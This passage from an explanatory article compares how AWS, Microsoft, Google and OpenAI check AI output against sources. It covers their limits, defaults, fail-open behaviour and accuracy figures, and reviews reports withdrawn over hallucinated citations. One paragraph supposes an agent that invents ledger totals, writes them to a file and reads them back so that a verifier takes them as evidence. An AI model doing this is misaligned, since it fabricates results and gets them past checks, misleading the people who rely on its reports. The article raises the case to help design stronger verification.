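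The rules can be wrong as well. If the software read Harlow's 60-day notice period as 90 days, it would reject correct answers and accept the agent's mistake. AWS supplies a report that scores how accurately the extracted rules represent the document and links each rule to its source. AWS also warns that automated reasoning can't predict events, resolve ambiguous situations or make subjective decisions, so it couldn't check the forecast or the recommendation in the Harlow note.

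The grounding services all limit the length of the responses they check, so customers have to split longer reports into pieces. AWS accepts up to 5,000 characters, roughly 800 words, and Google accepts 4,096 words and full stops. Microsoft accepts 7,500 characters, according to *快速入门:有据性检测(预览版)*, the Chinese edition of its quickstart guide. Each piece must also make clear what phrases such as "the contract" refer to.

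### How strict the defaults are

AWS offers two versions of its grounding check. The Classic version lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrasing. It would mark down the growth rate in the Harlow answer, for example. The Standard version allows for reasoning.

Customers get Classic unless they ask for Standard. An update that leaves out the version resets the check to Classic, so someone who changed only the text of the blocking message could accidentally make the check stricter. The two versions can score the same response differently, and AWS tells customers to retest their thresholds after switching.

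AWS suggests starting with a threshold of 0.7 for conversation and reasoning on Standard. In its threshold guidance, AWS explains that a higher threshold blocks more ungrounded text, but does not estimate how much grounded text it also blocks. Customers have to label some responses to find out.

Automated Reasoning checks instead apply their threshold to the translation of a response into logic. Language models do the translation, and if confidence in it falls below the threshold, the result is "translation ambiguous" rather than valid or invalid, according to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*. Raising the threshold therefore leaves more claims undecided, and the customer's own code determines whether those claims reach the reader.

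### Blocking, rewriting and failing open

A check that blocks unsupported claims has to act before anyone reads the text, which rules out some ways of delivering it. When an application streams a response as the model writes it, the AWS grounding check may not mark the response as irrelevant until the user has seen all of it. Automated Reasoning checks don't support streaming.

Microsoft's correction feature, still in preview, changes the text to match the source. If a summary gives a patient's name as Kevin and the source has Jane, the service substitutes Jane. In another example, a customer asks for the current interest rate and the model answers 5%. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%", and the service corrects the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%", leaving out the date the customer needs to judge whether the rate is current.

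That correction drops the date, which was the only clue that the figure might be old. If the rate had risen to 5% since July 2024, the correction would replace a true answer with an outdated one. Microsoft advises customers to use the most recent sources, but the rewriting step could also have kept "as of July 2024".

The explanations can also mislead. In Microsoft's quickstart example, a model's output gives pay as $12 an hour, but the source gives $10. The service correctly flags the claim but labels the relation "neutral" in its explanation, the usual label when a text doesn't address a claim. A gate that corrects contradictions and searches again when evidence is missing would run an unnecessary search instead of correcting the figure.

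OpenAI's check can let text through when the checking model fails. If the model returns malformed output, the library records the response as not flagged, with a confidence of zero and an error message in the details. If this happened to 2% of answers and the check otherwise missed 10% of unsupported claims, the miss rate would rise to about 12%, unless the developer's code looked for the error message and held those answers back.

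The check also ignores opinions, so a factual claim worded as an opinion might get past it.

Delay and price depend on what the customer wants back:

- Google states a delay of less than half a second, so a chatbot can check every reply.
- Microsoft's fast mode returns only a verdict. Explanations and corrections take longer, cost extra and require the customer's own deployment of a GPT model.
- AWS charges for each Automated Reasoning request whatever the result, and the delay grows with the number of variables in the policy.
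- OpenAI's check incurs the cost of searching the stored documents.

### Less support for agents

Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, has its own groundedness control, also in preview. For a model, the customer can choose whether the control annotates a response or blocks it. A customer can also add the control to an agent's settings, but it has no effect there. Microsoft lists this as a possible cause when an agent doesn't behave as its settings suggest. Someone who had tested the control on a model could easily assume that it also covered the agent built on that model.

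An add-on for LangChain, a library for building agents, fills part of this gap by sending the agent's finished answer to Microsoft's detection service. It takes evidence from the conversation, including tool results, which give the verifier at least part of the trace. By default, the add-on raises an error when the check fails, but it can be set to let the agent continue.

A tool result can contain information the agent made up. Suppose an agent can't open a ledger, writes a file of invented quarterly totals, and then reads the file back. The totals now appear in a tool result, and a verifier that treats every tool result as evidence will accept them. To catch this, the verifier has to trace each total to the call that first produced it, or fetch the ledger directly from the accounting system.

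### What the providers claim about accuracy

The documentation for Microsoft's service, the AWS grounding check and Google's service gives no false-block rates or miss rates. The examples show what each check should do, but they aren't test results.

For its other product, Automated Reasoning checks, AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). This figure is a best case, and it doesn't measure how often the checks miss incorrect responses. It also won't hold for every customer. AWS acknowledged that results depend on how well a policy is defined when it added tools for improving policies in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026).

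Research on a similar design offers some support. Bayless and colleagues built ARC, a system that uses language models to translate policies, and then individual statements, into logic. According to *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), ARC's soundness exceeded 99% on benchmarks, with almost no false positives, meaning invalid statements that the system accepts. This suggests that ARC misses very few invalid statements. It doesn't show how often ARC blocks valid ones, because a system that refused to validate most statements could also be very sound.

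On its product page, Microsoft offers to "ensure outputs are reliable, accurate, and grounded in data". But when it introduced the correction feature, it stressed that better reliability did not guarantee perfection, as The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reported. The interest-rate example shows that this earlier, more cautious description fits the product better.

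Shelf, a company that sells knowledge-management software, tested Microsoft's detection service on a set of answers that included deliberately altered ones. Precision was 73% and recall was 35%, so the service missed almost two-thirds of the altered answers, and more than a quarter of its flags were mistakes.

Calculating a false-block rate from those figures requires knowing what share of the answers were altered. If half were, the service flagged about 13% of the sound answers. With the same error rates, on text where only 5% of answers were wrong, about 12% of the answers it blocked would be wrong. Shelf has a commercial interest in the subject and its post is undated, so the test is weak evidence about the current service. It is still a reason for customers to run a similar test before relying on the product.

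### Failures that outsiders found

In October 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) described how a researcher had flagged hallucinations in a report that Deloitte wrote for the Australian government on its welfare system. According to AB magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA, a similar case followed at Deloitte Canada a month later, and the firm acknowledged the errors in both reports and submitted amended versions.

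Reported failures are useful mainly for working out which step of a gate could have caught a particular error. They can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many comparable reports went unexamined. They are even less informative about false blocks, because a reader can't notice that a sound claim is missing.

The best documented of these cases concerns an October 2025 KPMG report on agentic AI. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, investigated the report's 45 citations. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* reported that only five accurately pointed to real, uncorrupted sources and that 40 of the titles were fake. In June 2026, the OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* recorded the case as an AI incident, citing misleading case studies as well as the false citations. KPMG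 then dropped the report, according to a headline collected by the AI Incident Database.

The four grounding checks described above would be poorly suited to catching the fake references, because they compare text with documents the customer supplies, and no one can supply a document that doesn't exist. A gate would have to treat every reference as a claim that a document exists, then search for its title, author and link. Checking the link alone might not be enough, since a false title can appear with a working link. The extractor would also have to keep the reference list, which Metropolitansky and Larson left out of their coverage test.

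To check a case study of how a company uses AI, the gate needs different evidence, either the company's own account or another source that describes the same project. A page that merely mentions the company and AI is not enough, although it would pass a relevance check, as most of the cited pages did in Onweller and colleagues' test of research agents.

EY Canada recalled a 2025 report in May 2026, after an investigation estimated that up to 60% of its references were hallucinated. AB magazine also describes a contradiction in the report that a claim-checking gate could have caught without any outside source. The executive summary valued the global market for loyalty points at more than US$200 billion and unused points at 30–50% of that, or US$60–100 billion, but later pages valued unused points alone at more than US$200 billion.

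A gate that checks each claim separately could pass both figures if it found a source for each, and a calculator would confirm that 30–50% of 200 is 60–100. The gate has to compare the extracted claims with one another to catch the conflict. Decontextualisation helps because the two figures look compatible until each claim is rewritten to specify whether it concerns all loyalty points or only unused ones. The comparison would show that at least one figure is wrong, but the gate would need the original market data to determine which.
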